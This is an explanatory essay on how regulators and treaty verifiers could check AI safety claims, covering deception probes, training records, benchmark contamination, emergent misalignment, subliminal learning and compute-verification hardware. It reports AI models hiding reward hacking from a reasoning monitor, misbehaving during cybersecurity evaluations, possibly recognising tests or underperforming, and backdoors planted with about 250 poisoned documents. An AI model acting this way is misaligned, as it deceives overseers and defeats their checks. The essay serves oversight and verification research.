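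To show that governments already rely on such tests, Seth and Sankarapu compiled 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments. They compared the model access that each instrument's accepted evidence presupposes with the access that independent evaluators normally get. A red rating means checking the claims would take access that these evaluators don't have at scale. Amber means special arrangements could partly close the gap, and green means evaluators can routinely check the claims.

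No instrument in their inventory is fully green. Three entries are red: parts of the EU's AI Act, California's SB-53, and SB-1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed. Sixteen are amber, Singapore's testing framework falls between green and amber, and a UN resolution has no rating.

This survey supports Seth and Sankarapu's case less well than the logical argument does. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest, and their text mentions four red entries where the inventory shows three. More importantly, they inferred some of the demands. SB-53 requires developers to report on catastrophic risk and give prompt notice of serious incidents. Seth and Sankarapu reason that such reports make sense only if a developer can show the absence of hidden objectives and of early signs that people are losing control.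 A legislator could reply that developers can comply by disclosing what they know, even if nobody can prove that absence.

Behavioural tests are enough for many narrower claims. Seth and Sankarapu accept them as evidence that a model has a certain capability, that its bias stays within stated limits, or that it withstands a specified kind of attack. They rate Singapore's framework highest because most of its claims are of this type. To the objection that aircraft and medical devices are also approved largely on the basis of tests, they answer that engineers know much better how those products fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions the products will face.

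Developers can also limit the damage a model could do, whatever its objectives, by restricting its permissions and monitoring its actions. If those controls hold, a regulator may not need to know what those objectives are. Seth and Sankarapu think these controls are useful but address a different question.

### Evidence from inside the model

When a model's outputs can't show whether a safety score is valid, its internal workings might. A linear probe is a simple statistical classifier that uses the numbers inside a running model to estimate whether, for example, the model is lying. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones.

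Those rates are impressive, but their value depends on how common deception is. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a set of 100,000 answers will contain 100 deceptive ones. A probe that catches 95 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones will flag 95 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones, so about 91 per cent of its alarms will be false. An inspector could still use the probe to decide which answers to examine, but not as proof that an answer is deceptive.

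A probe's score can also be invalid. Researchers train the probe on examples they have labelled as honest or deceptive, often from situations they set up themselves. It may learn to detect something that merely accompanies deception in those examples, such as a fictional setting or a particular topic. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of anxiety. Models also store many concepts in overlapping patterns, which makes it harder to establish what a probe responds to.

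Seth and Sankarapu recognise this as the strongest objection to their own proposal. They suggest requiring three kinds of evidence, each of which could fail in a different way. The developer would first show that a probe detects the relevant state on examples the verifier chose. Next, it would alter the parts of the model that seem responsible and show that the behaviour changes as predicted. Finally, it would compare the model before and after safety training to show that the training produced the mechanism. An independent body would set the minimum results in advance, and the verifier would repeat the work inside a secure enclave.

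Seth and Sankarapu consider parts of this practical for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet for the largest ones. The proposal also starts with claims that testers can define, such as that a model reliably refuses to give detailed instructions for a biological weapon. It would not directly establish that a model has no hidden objectives. If the pilot failed to produce reproducible evidence, they would have governments ask developers for narrower claims, which seems right.

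### How testers could establish validity

The most direct way to test whether a safety score is valid is to compare it with what happens after the model's release. Developers could register each model's scores and a forecast of its failures in use, then count the failures. They would have only a few dozen models to compare, far fewer than the 799 drivers in the Swedish breath-alcohol study. They could start soon with common harms such as fraud or bad medical advice. There are no outcomes to count for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a score that predicts fraud may not predict harm involving weapons.

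Useful outcome data also have to be collected on purpose. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and both report 94 per cent accuracy. The first introduced the system in a random order so that it could compare patients with and without it, and records every case in which a doctor overrules the result. Only this hospital could tell whether the system is helping its patients, because the second has only the accuracy figure.

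Events can also correct a judgement based mainly on tests. In its report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company cited greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations.

Testers could also use an equivalent of a reference material, such as the gas police use to check a breathalyzer. Researchers can train a known flaw into a model and see whether an auditor finds it, although they can't make a model of known dangerousness. Seth and Sankarapu describe an exercise in which teams searched for hidden objectives without knowing what they were. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did considerably better than a team without access to the data. Since the teams differed in other ways too, the result doesn't show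 how much the tools contributed.

Such exercises can supply the missing q. If an audit method finds the planted objective in all of 20 models, it probably misses fewer than about 14 per cent, by the rule for zero failures (3/n gives 15, and the exact formula slightly less). With a miss rate of 14 per cent, a clean audit would reduce a suspicion of 10 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. This works only if natural flaws are about as hard to find as planted ones. A flaw that arises by accident in a large training run might be subtler than one that researchers added deliberately, or the model might be better at hiding it. Clinical chemists have the same worry about reference samples, which may react differently in an instrument from a patient's blood. They use the term commutability for the property of reacting in the same way.

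Attestation would help because a hash lets every laboratory confirm that it has the same reference model. The developers being audited must not know the planted flaws in advance, or they could adjust their methods to find those specific flaws. The parties could publish the hashes first and reveal the flaws after the audits.

A third check is for several laboratories to test the same model independently and compare their results. Metrologists do this routinely, and the spread of results often reveals errors that no single laboratory had included in its stated uncertainty. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024, began with a pilot of this kind. Institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore led joint tests of Llama 3.1 405B's academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make up answers. The main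 purpose was to explore how to make tests more reproducible across countries, rather than to measure how closely the institutes' results agreed. Later exercises covered more languages and also tested AI agents.

For an agreement between states, the useful figure would be how much results vary between institutes that receive the same model and the same written definition of the property but design their own tests. If their estimates of a failure rate ranged from 1 to 8 per cent, a treaty limit of 2 per cent would be unenforceable, however securely each institute signed its result. If they all ran the same questions with the same program, close agreement would show mainly that they had followed the instructions. Institutes could also agree because their results are distorted in the same way, as Caban points out. For example, a model that could detect every institute's test would produce the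 same reassuring result in all of them.

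## When does the training record help to judge a safety score?

When several institutes make the same error in testing a model, the cause may be its training, which took place before any of them received it. For instance, the developer may have trained the model on the test questions or penalised it for mentioning misconduct. A detailed training record would contain evidence of either. An entry in the record can therefore give a regulator reason to doubt a safety score, although being able to trace a model's training does not establish that its score is valid.

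Many other problems leave no entry, because they arise in the design of the test or in how people use the model:

| Why the score may mislead | What a training record could contain |
|---|---|
| The model saw the questions during training | The questions, or copies of them, in the data |
| The developer penalised the signs that monitors look for | The reward program and the text it received |
| Some training tasks rewarded misconduct | The tasks and their scoring rules |
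| The test rejects correct answers | Nothing |
| Nobody has defined the harm clearly | Nothing |
| Users make different requests from the testers | Nothing |

### A coding test that models had already seen

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, each from a real fault report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the old code, writes a change, and passes if the changed program passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and developers soon reported their scores on it whenever they launched a model. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, and a training record could have helped with only one.

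The first reason is that models had seen some of the problems. The 12 projects are public, so many developers train models on their code, including the corrections that programmers made after each fault report. OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original correction or details of the wording for at least some problems. Gemini recited the task and the corrected line of code for one problem when given only its identification number.

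An auditor with access to the training data could look for such overlaps directly. Hashes match only identical files, so the auditor would have to search the text for shorter passages. Benchmark designers can make the search easier by putting a canary string, a unique piece of text, in every file of the test. Developers are supposed to exclude any document that contains the string, and an auditor can check whether they did. This check will miss a forum post that discusses the answer, because the post won't contain the string.

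A complete record of the training data can support the conclusion that a text was absent from it, which questioning the model can't do. If a model reproduces an answer word for word, the auditor knows that the answer was in its training data, but a model that can't reproduce it may still have benefited from training on it. Even the date of the newest training document would be useful, because testers could choose problems that nobody had published by then. The date would have to cover every phase of training, including any late fine-tuning.

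The record would not show how much a model had gained from its training data. The hidden tests for one problem required a new option, edit_only, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 supplied it and wrote in its reasoning that the option had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. It had probably learned this from the release notes, which a human programmer might also have read. Almost any developer of a coding model would have those notes in its data, so finding them there would cast some doubt on every model's score without identifying which answers came from memory.

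OpenAI's second reason is that some of the tests are flawed. It selected 138 problems that o3, one of its earlier models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the solution. One test, for example, required a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for, such as fixes for two other faults that the original programmer had corrected at the same time. These flaws would affect even a model that had never seen the projects' code, and no training record could reveal them.

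However, the flaws in the tests helped to expose the memorised answers. If the 82 flawed problems were impossible to solve from their descriptions, a model without prior knowledge could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. A higher score would suggest that the model had already seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is 6.2 per cent of the benchmark. The best published score had risen by about as much in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. Memorisation could therefore have been large enough to produce that improvement, though the comparison doesn't prove that it did.

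The research group Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark. OpenAI switched to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of exposure.

A regulator also has to consider whether training on test questions makes a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Training on the questions in a test of dangerous abilities will make it look more dangerous, which a cautious regulator might accept, but training on the questions in a test of refusals will make it look safer. The entry in the data record would look much the same in either case. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report already has a section on contaminated evaluation data as one of the things that might distort its picture of a model's goals.

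### A penalty applied to written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of misconduct, usually with another model. One common form is reward hacking, in which a model uses a shortcut to earn a high score in training without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

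Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an analysis of an existing small run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

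Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start, about 11 of them silently. If the number of hacks rose by 26 per cent, like the suspicious features, it hacked 126 tasks at the end, about 46 of them silently. The silent hacks would have quadrupled while a monitor that counted hacking terms reported an improvement of 61 per cent. By the same figures, the number of hacks for each mention rose by a factor of

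1.26 / 0.39 ≈ 3.2.

The monitor had lost its calibration, in the sense used for measuring instruments. Its reading still depended on the quantity it was meant to measure, but the relation between the two had changed during the run.

An enclave could have signed the 61 per cent figure correctly. A regulator who also had the reward program, and could see that it received the model's reasoning along with its answer, would have known to distrust the improvement. The penalty probably caused the improvement, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reward program did not receive the reasoning. But knowing about the penalty is not enough to correct the figure. Google had to examine the model's solutions to find out that hacking had increased.

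A developer that makes such a mistake doesn't know about it, so its training plan will list no penalty on the reasoning, and a hash of that plan would falsely reassure a verifier. To catch the mistake, the verifier needs the program that actually ran and a sample of the text that program received. The incident happened during reinforcement learning, which the proofs designed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do not yet cover. For now, a verifier would mostly have to rely on the developer's own signed logs for that phase of training.

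More common training choices can also make written reasoning a worse guide. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. A model with more control could more easily leave out incriminating remarks. The researchers also found that better base models are better at reasoning without writing anything down. They call their measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model, but expect monitoring to get harder as models improve.

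These choices are so common that finding them in a record would rarely distinguish one model from another. Direct tests are needed to do that. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

A record of training tasks could at least help auditors decide what to test. After its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up, which the model can complete only by going outside the permitted targets. It is also repairing or removing training environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring) that reward misconduct. An outside auditor who had seen a list of those environments might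 have thought of the new exercise earlier, though Anthropic still calls the whole subject "unsettled science".

### What the data don't reveal about behaviour

In the cases of SWE-bench Verified and the misplaced penalty, researchers understood what the relevant entry in the training record meant. A model that has seen a test's answers will do better on it, and a model penalised for its reasoning will change its reasoning. Nobody can yet say what most of a training record implies about the model's behaviour.

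One much-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task causes it to misbehave in unrelated areas. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on only insecure code. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money. Someone who had read the training data would probably have expected the model only to write worse code.

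Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and measured eight kinds of misconduct, from deception to discrimination. To check that the bad answers caused the effect, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these models showed almost no misconduct. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct could differ greatly in which kinds they showed, so a regulator who correctly predicted the overall rate from the data would still not know which kinds to expect. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some think the training strengthens a villainous character already latent in the model, some think the model infers a bad intention from the data, and others think the training process itself explains the effect.

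Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently, and that larger models were more susceptible. In most cases, developers could avoid it by stopping training earlier and still keep more than 90 per cent of the improvement on the intended task. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier researchers had reported that a little further training could quickly correct an affected model, but most of that apparent improvement disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

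If these results hold up, two models could learn from identical data and only one would misbehave, because it was larger or trained for longer. A signed list of the data would not distinguish them. The model's size and number of training steps, which are also in the record, might help a little, and the checkpoints would help more. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends testing models at intermediate checkpoints as well as at the end, and a verifier could do this with checkpoints whose hashes the developer had logged during the run. Seth and Sankarapu's proposed comparison of a model before and after safety training also depends on having a genuine earlier copy.

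Training data that looks harmless can also pass on unwanted traits. In one experiment on subliminal learning, researchers told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it write lists of numbers. They deleted everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on them. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than before, even though an auditor who read every list would have found no mention of cats.

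The effect isn't limited to numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a favourite animal to paraphrase ordinary texts, and checked that the paraphrases were faithful. When the teacher preferred dolphins and the texts had nothing to do with them, its students chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often. When the texts contradicted the preference, the increase was 18.1 points. Filtering by content therefore looks inadequate, but the researchers suggest that tracking where data came from, and testing the model that produced it, may still work. This is a good argument for recording provenance, because an auditor who can't find anything wrong with a text may still learn something from knowing which model wrote it.

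Statistical methods for tracing a behaviour back to particular training data could in principle replace reading the data. They estimate how much each piece of data pushed the model towards a given answer. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these methods on three small models. The best one sometimes worked very well. In one model, the top-ranked tenth of the tokens was enough to pass on a love of dogs as strongly as the whole dataset. For elephants, the same method on the same model separated the data much less clearly, and the researchers found no consistent explanation for such differences. The auditor also has to specify the behaviour in advance, so can't use these methods to look for an unknown one.

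Subliminal learning may turn out to be a minor danger. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in open models it occurred only with LoRA fine-tuning and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, a student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the prompt used in training, but in only 13 per cent with no prompt. Other researchers have reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's fine-tuning method is secret, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether LoRA explains those cases too. If they are right, an auditor judging whether a dataset is risky would need the fine-tuning method and the prompts as well as the data.

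### Searching for a few harmful documents

A third difficulty is the size of the datasets. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model, which made it produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

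Take a dataset of one billion documents, 250 of them harmful, and an auditor who checks one million at random. Each harmful document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22 per cent.

| Documents checked, out of one billion | Chance of finding at least one of the 250 |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.5% |
| 1 million | 22% |
| 10 million | 92% |
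| 12 million | 95% |

As with false training steps, random checks work well only if the fraud makes up a sizeable share of the record. An attacker who needs only a fixed number of documents becomes harder to catch as the dataset grows. If 250 of ten billion documents were planted, a million random checks would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of finding even one.

The table also assumes that the auditor recognises a harmful document on sight. A program could read the whole dataset, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000, it would raise a million false alarms and at most 250 correct ones.

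Signed data manifests list the sources of the files, so the auditor can narrow the search. If all 250 harmful documents are among 10 million from websites that anyone can edit, and the auditor uses the million checks there, each harmful document has a 1 in 10 chance of being checked. The chance of missing all of them is 0.9²⁵⁰, or about 4 in a trillion. An attacker who expected this would try to get the documents into a more trusted source, which is presumably harder.

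### Why other industries accept evidence about the process

These results suggest that regulators can't judge a model from its training record. But regulators in other industries approve dangerous products partly on evidence of how the manufacturer made them, because some required failure rates are too low to confirm by testing the product.

The classic papers concern aircraft software. For failures that could cause a crash, aviation authorities aim for a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule for zero failures, engineers would need some 3 billion hours without a failure to support that figure, or about 340,000 years with one test machine. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that such testing is impracticable. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar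 conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered an observer with no other evidence who has seen a program run for x hours without failing. For that observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours is about

x / (x + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is only one half. To be 99 per cent sure that the next 1,000 hours will be free of failures, an observer would need to have seen 99,000 hours without one.

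Advocates of training records can apply this argument to AI. If society could tolerate a catastrophe in no more than one in a billion conversations, testers would need about 3 billion conversations without one, and the model would have to be unable to recognise any of them as a test. A regulator who insisted on validating a safety score against outcomes would therefore be waiting for evidence that can't be gathered in time. On this view, the regulator should specify a sound training process and use attestation to confirm that the developer followed it.

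Regulators already let some makers of sterile injections release a batch based on its recorded temperature, pressure and time in the steriliser, without testing the product for sterility. This practice, called parametric release, is allowed because the sterility test can't reliably detect rare contamination. The standard test for a large batch uses 20 containers. If 1 in 100 containers were contaminated, the test would miss it 82 per cent of the time, and the usual target is at most one contaminated container in a million.

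The steriliser's record can replace the test because microbiologists have measured what heat does to bacteria. They expose heat-resistant spores to a given temperature for different lengths of time and count the survivors. If each minute at 121 °C kills 90 per cent of the spores, then

expected survivors after t minutes = starting number × 10⁻ᵗ.

If there are a million spores at the start, the expected number left after 12 minutes is 10⁻⁶, which means about a one-in-a-million chance that any spore survives. Nobody can observe a probability this small directly, so engineers extrapolate it from a curve with many measured points. The record consists of temperatures and times, which calibrated instruments can measure with a known uncertainty. The manufacturer needs both these traceable measurements and evidence, from separate work, that they matter for safety.

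Aircraft software is a weaker precedent. The main standard, DO-178C, requires more reviews and tests when a failure would have worse consequences, but no experiment has established that following it produces a failure rate of one in a billion. Neither of the 1993 papers concluded that a good process could establish that rate. Confidence in the standard rests largely on experience, since airliners have flown an enormous number of hours and investigators study the causes of each crash.

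Even this experience doesn't protect against a mistake in the requirements. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software that pushed the nose down relied on a single sensor. When the sensor failed, the software did what its designers specified, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Better records of how programmers implemented the specification would not have helped, because the specification was wrong.

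AI researchers have begun work that could connect a training process to its results. Google's two runs, one with the penalty on reasoning and one without, are a small experiment of this type, and so are the control models of Domingues and colleagues. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several training set-ups. They want to use measurements to settle questions that people now debate mostly with qualitative arguments.

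The experiments can identify some practices that make a model worse or a monitor less reliable, so a regulator could reasonably forbid those practices and check the record for them. But none of the experiments provides the equivalent of a survival curve for spores, which would show that a given amount of safety training lowers the rate of some serious failure by a known factor. Measured effects have often differed from one model to the next, as with the 2 models out of 12.

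AI developers also change their training process much faster than drug makers change their manufacturing process. A drug maker that alters its sterilisation cycle has to validate the new cycle before relying on its records, and may then use it for years. AI developers typically change the data, model size and training methods with each generation, often within months. By the time anyone had counted enough failures to validate one training process, the developer would probably have replaced it.

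## What could each verification proposal for AI agreements certify?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI this year, they would have to choose their rules before anyone knows which training processes produce safe models. Several research groups have nevertheless designed whole systems for verifying such an agreement. The five questions about certified claims apply to each system: whether the record is authentic, whether the recorded event happened, whether anything is missing, how uncertain the quantity is, and whether that quantity measures what matters.

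### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, divides a verifier's work into four tasks. For computing that a state declares, the verifier checks that models and their outputs were produced as the state claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. To detect undeclared computing, the verifier accounts for how computing time at known data centres was used, and looks for data centres or scattered chips that nobody reported.

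Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence for verifying AI agreements: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They intend each layer, once complete, to be enough on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

Only the three layers that depend on people could start with little preparation. If each independently has an even chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 88 per cent. But a secret project with a small and loyal staff might well defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. If those two always succeed or fail together, the figure drops to 75 per cent. The technical layers would help a great deal because staff loyalty doesn't affect a power meter's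 reading. However, Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could probably get around those layers until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems.

They also leave the fifth question to others. A verifier who is sure that a training run stayed below X operations, or that a model scored below Y on a test of some risk, still needs a separate analysis of whether the rule addresses the original worry. More layers make it harder to lie about compliance, but they all check compliance with the same rule.

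### Three goals, and why one of them is a stand-in

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects powerful AI to kill everyone if it is built under present conditions. The paper covers three goals: locating AI chips, ruling out large training runs on known chips, and certifying the results of model evaluations.

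Locating chips is the most like ordinary measurement, since an inspector can count them. The main uncertainty is which chips to count. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) holds that most graphics chips outside data centres are too weak to need monitoring for now, though states will have to revisit the definition as algorithms improve. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Two inspectors could count perfectly and still report different totals if only one includes gaming computers. Even a complete count would show only who is able to train a large model.

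To rule out large runs, inspectors would account for the chips' time and repeat some of the declared work. This would give them good evidence about training compute, which Scher and Thiergart acknowledge is a substitute for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Ideally, they write, states might allow AI development only on the basis of such a case. They chose a compute threshold as their example because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for anyone to specify what an adequate safety case would contain.

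Certifying an evaluation requires that the tester has the right model, that neither side's secrets leak, and that the test is effective. Secure hardware could help with the first two, at least against opponents weaker than a state. Scher and Thiergart warn that the third, validity, may remain out of reach for many important properties even if engineers solve the rest.

### A data centre that neither side controls

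Harack and Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and their colleagues deliberately assume a hard case. They suppose that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work.

Under these assumptions, they judge that states could verify a shared research project today. Checking rules on computing in data centres isn't possible now but should be after about five years of serious effort. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would be only partly verifiable even then. Their design for data centres works as follows:

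1. Hardware at the prover's data centre makes hashes of the code, weights and other data in use.
2. The prover sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that the parties have built together and guard together.
3. Machines there check the data against the hashes and run the verifier's tests, which may themselves be secret.
4. Only the results leave the building.

The hashes could come from the confidential computing features of existing AI chips or from new network equipment that hashes all traffic. If states used both, a cheat would have to defeat two different roots of trust. Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices to new features on the AI chips, partly because nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Simpler devices don't need the most advanced factories, so rivals could make them together.

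Their design answers the first two questions well, and mutual inspection helps with the third where inspectors have access. They treat the acceptable level of uncertainty as a political choice, because greater certainty takes more money and reduces secrecy and speed. This level corresponds to what metrologists call target measurement uncertainty, a limit chosen to suit the measurement's intended use, which here is a treaty.

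If a test is secret, the prover can't see what it measures, and someone might use a supposed biosecurity test to search the model for military secrets. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend work on "meta-evaluations", which would show that a private test does what its owner declares. A meta-evaluation could establish that the test covers pathogens and not missiles, but not that a model with a low score is of little use to an attacker.

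### Hardware built for verification

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which would put a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that can destroy the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could copy the chip's memory from time to time, compare the copies with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip may exchange data with. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

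A guard can enforce a rule as well as record what happened. If it blocks a chip from connecting to more than a fixed number of others, the verifier has less history to reconstruct and more reason to inspect the guard. But chips without a guard aren't covered. If the guard counts operations, someone still has to calibrate the count, and the guard will enforce the limit even if it is badly chosen. Whoever controls the guard's software might also be able to disable a rival's computers, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that several parties approve any enforcement action.

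Other designs only collect evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes purpose-built taps on a cluster's network to provide raw evidence of how the cluster used its time, for other people to analyse. The paper states explicitly that the taps do not determine which work an agreement should allow, whether the declared work complies, or whether the operator has other chips elsewhere.

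*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, likewise separates collecting evidence from evaluating it. The system's records could identify every forward pass (one run of an input through a model) and link it to the machine and the time. Several computers with different trusted components would then repeat the work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that rivals do not need a chip they both trust. Similarly, in a drink-driving case, two laboratories can each test half of a blood sample, so neither side has to accept the other's instrument.

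The same essay argues that totals, such as a model's training FLOPs or the share of computing that went to training, reveal too little to rule out covert development. Detailed records of each computation would let the parties check compliance with much more specific rules, if they can agree on any.

Estimates of when such hardware could be ready differ widely. Harack and colleagues think a determined effort might design, build and install some off-chip devices in several months, while Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they cover to need years of research first. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of "ready", since a working tap is much easier to build than one that a hostile state can examine for a year without learning to fool it.

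### Plan A: first a freeze, then a rising ceiling

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, says the United States and China would begin by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips, tracing existing ones, and moving them to licensed sites that the other country's auditors may inspect. The team estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and the monitoring equipment is supposedly one to two years away.

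*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a first stage in which new training runs pause worldwide while data centres keep running approved models. Checking that the chips do only inference is called inference-only verification. After long negotiations, training resumes with much more openness. Leading companies publish their algorithms and give access to their models, but keep the weights secret. A ceiling on capabilities rises at the same pace for both countries until the mid-2030s, when they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work on making more advanced ones safe.

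The two stages need different evidence. During the pause, a verifier must confirm that nobody trained a new model on the monitored chips. Once the ceiling starts to rise, the verifier must confirm that each new model is below it, which requires a valid measure of ability. Ability would be difficult to measure if models recognised tests or deliberately underperformed.

Plan A relies mainly on control and doesn't assume that these later models are trustworthy. It keeps them in guarded data centres with little outside bandwidth, where people and other AIs monitor them. An auditor can inspect much of that directly. But the parties would still need to know how good the models are at hacking and persuasion, because a data centre that can contain a model with mediocre hacking skills might not contain a much more skilled one.

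*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that an attempt to follow the plan in the AI Futures Project's scenario would fail to achieve the project's own goals. The parties could see each other's computing and still not know what to do about it. For example, American auditors could consider a Chinese training method dangerous while Chinese auditors do not, even if both have complete and accurate records of it.

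### Can a verifier tell training from inference?

The first stage depends on distinguishing training from inference. One way to enforce this distinction is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Suppose a cabinet of chips may exchange 10 megabytes a second with the outside, which is probably enough for the text of prompts and answers. One set of gradients for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, is a terabyte and would take about 28 hours to send, whereas ordinary training exchanges gradients every few seconds.

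*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* supports this idea with simple experiments, but identifies better methods of distributed training as the main threat to it. These methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and compress what they exchange. If a group computes for 5 minutes and then needs 45 minutes to send a compressed update of 27 gigabytes, training takes ten times as long as the computation alone would. That would slow training severely but not stop it.

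The slowdown needed depends on how much computing power is unmonitored. If 0.1 per cent of the world's computing power is hidden, a cheat can train there at a thousandth of full speed, so slowing the monitored chips by much more than a thousandfold achieves little. If 1.5 per cent is hidden, the limit is about 67-fold. A tenfold slowdown is below both limits.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, which argues for the company's own design, proposes adding a device that reroutes traffic at random. The design would certify that frontier training is either absent or so expensive that training a model ten times larger than today's makes no economic sense. That expense could deter a company, but a government that expected a decisive military advantage might still pay it.

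Verifiers could also regularly erase the chips' memory and reload only approved weights, so that any training in progress is lost. But in an early test, provably wiping one cabinet of chips took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

A third method is replay. Devices record what enters and leaves each group of chips, the verifier picks a few outputs at random, and separate machines repeat the computations behind them. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a version in which an auditing computer then signs a short statement that the exchange complied with the treaty and that rerunning the inputs reproduced the recorded output.

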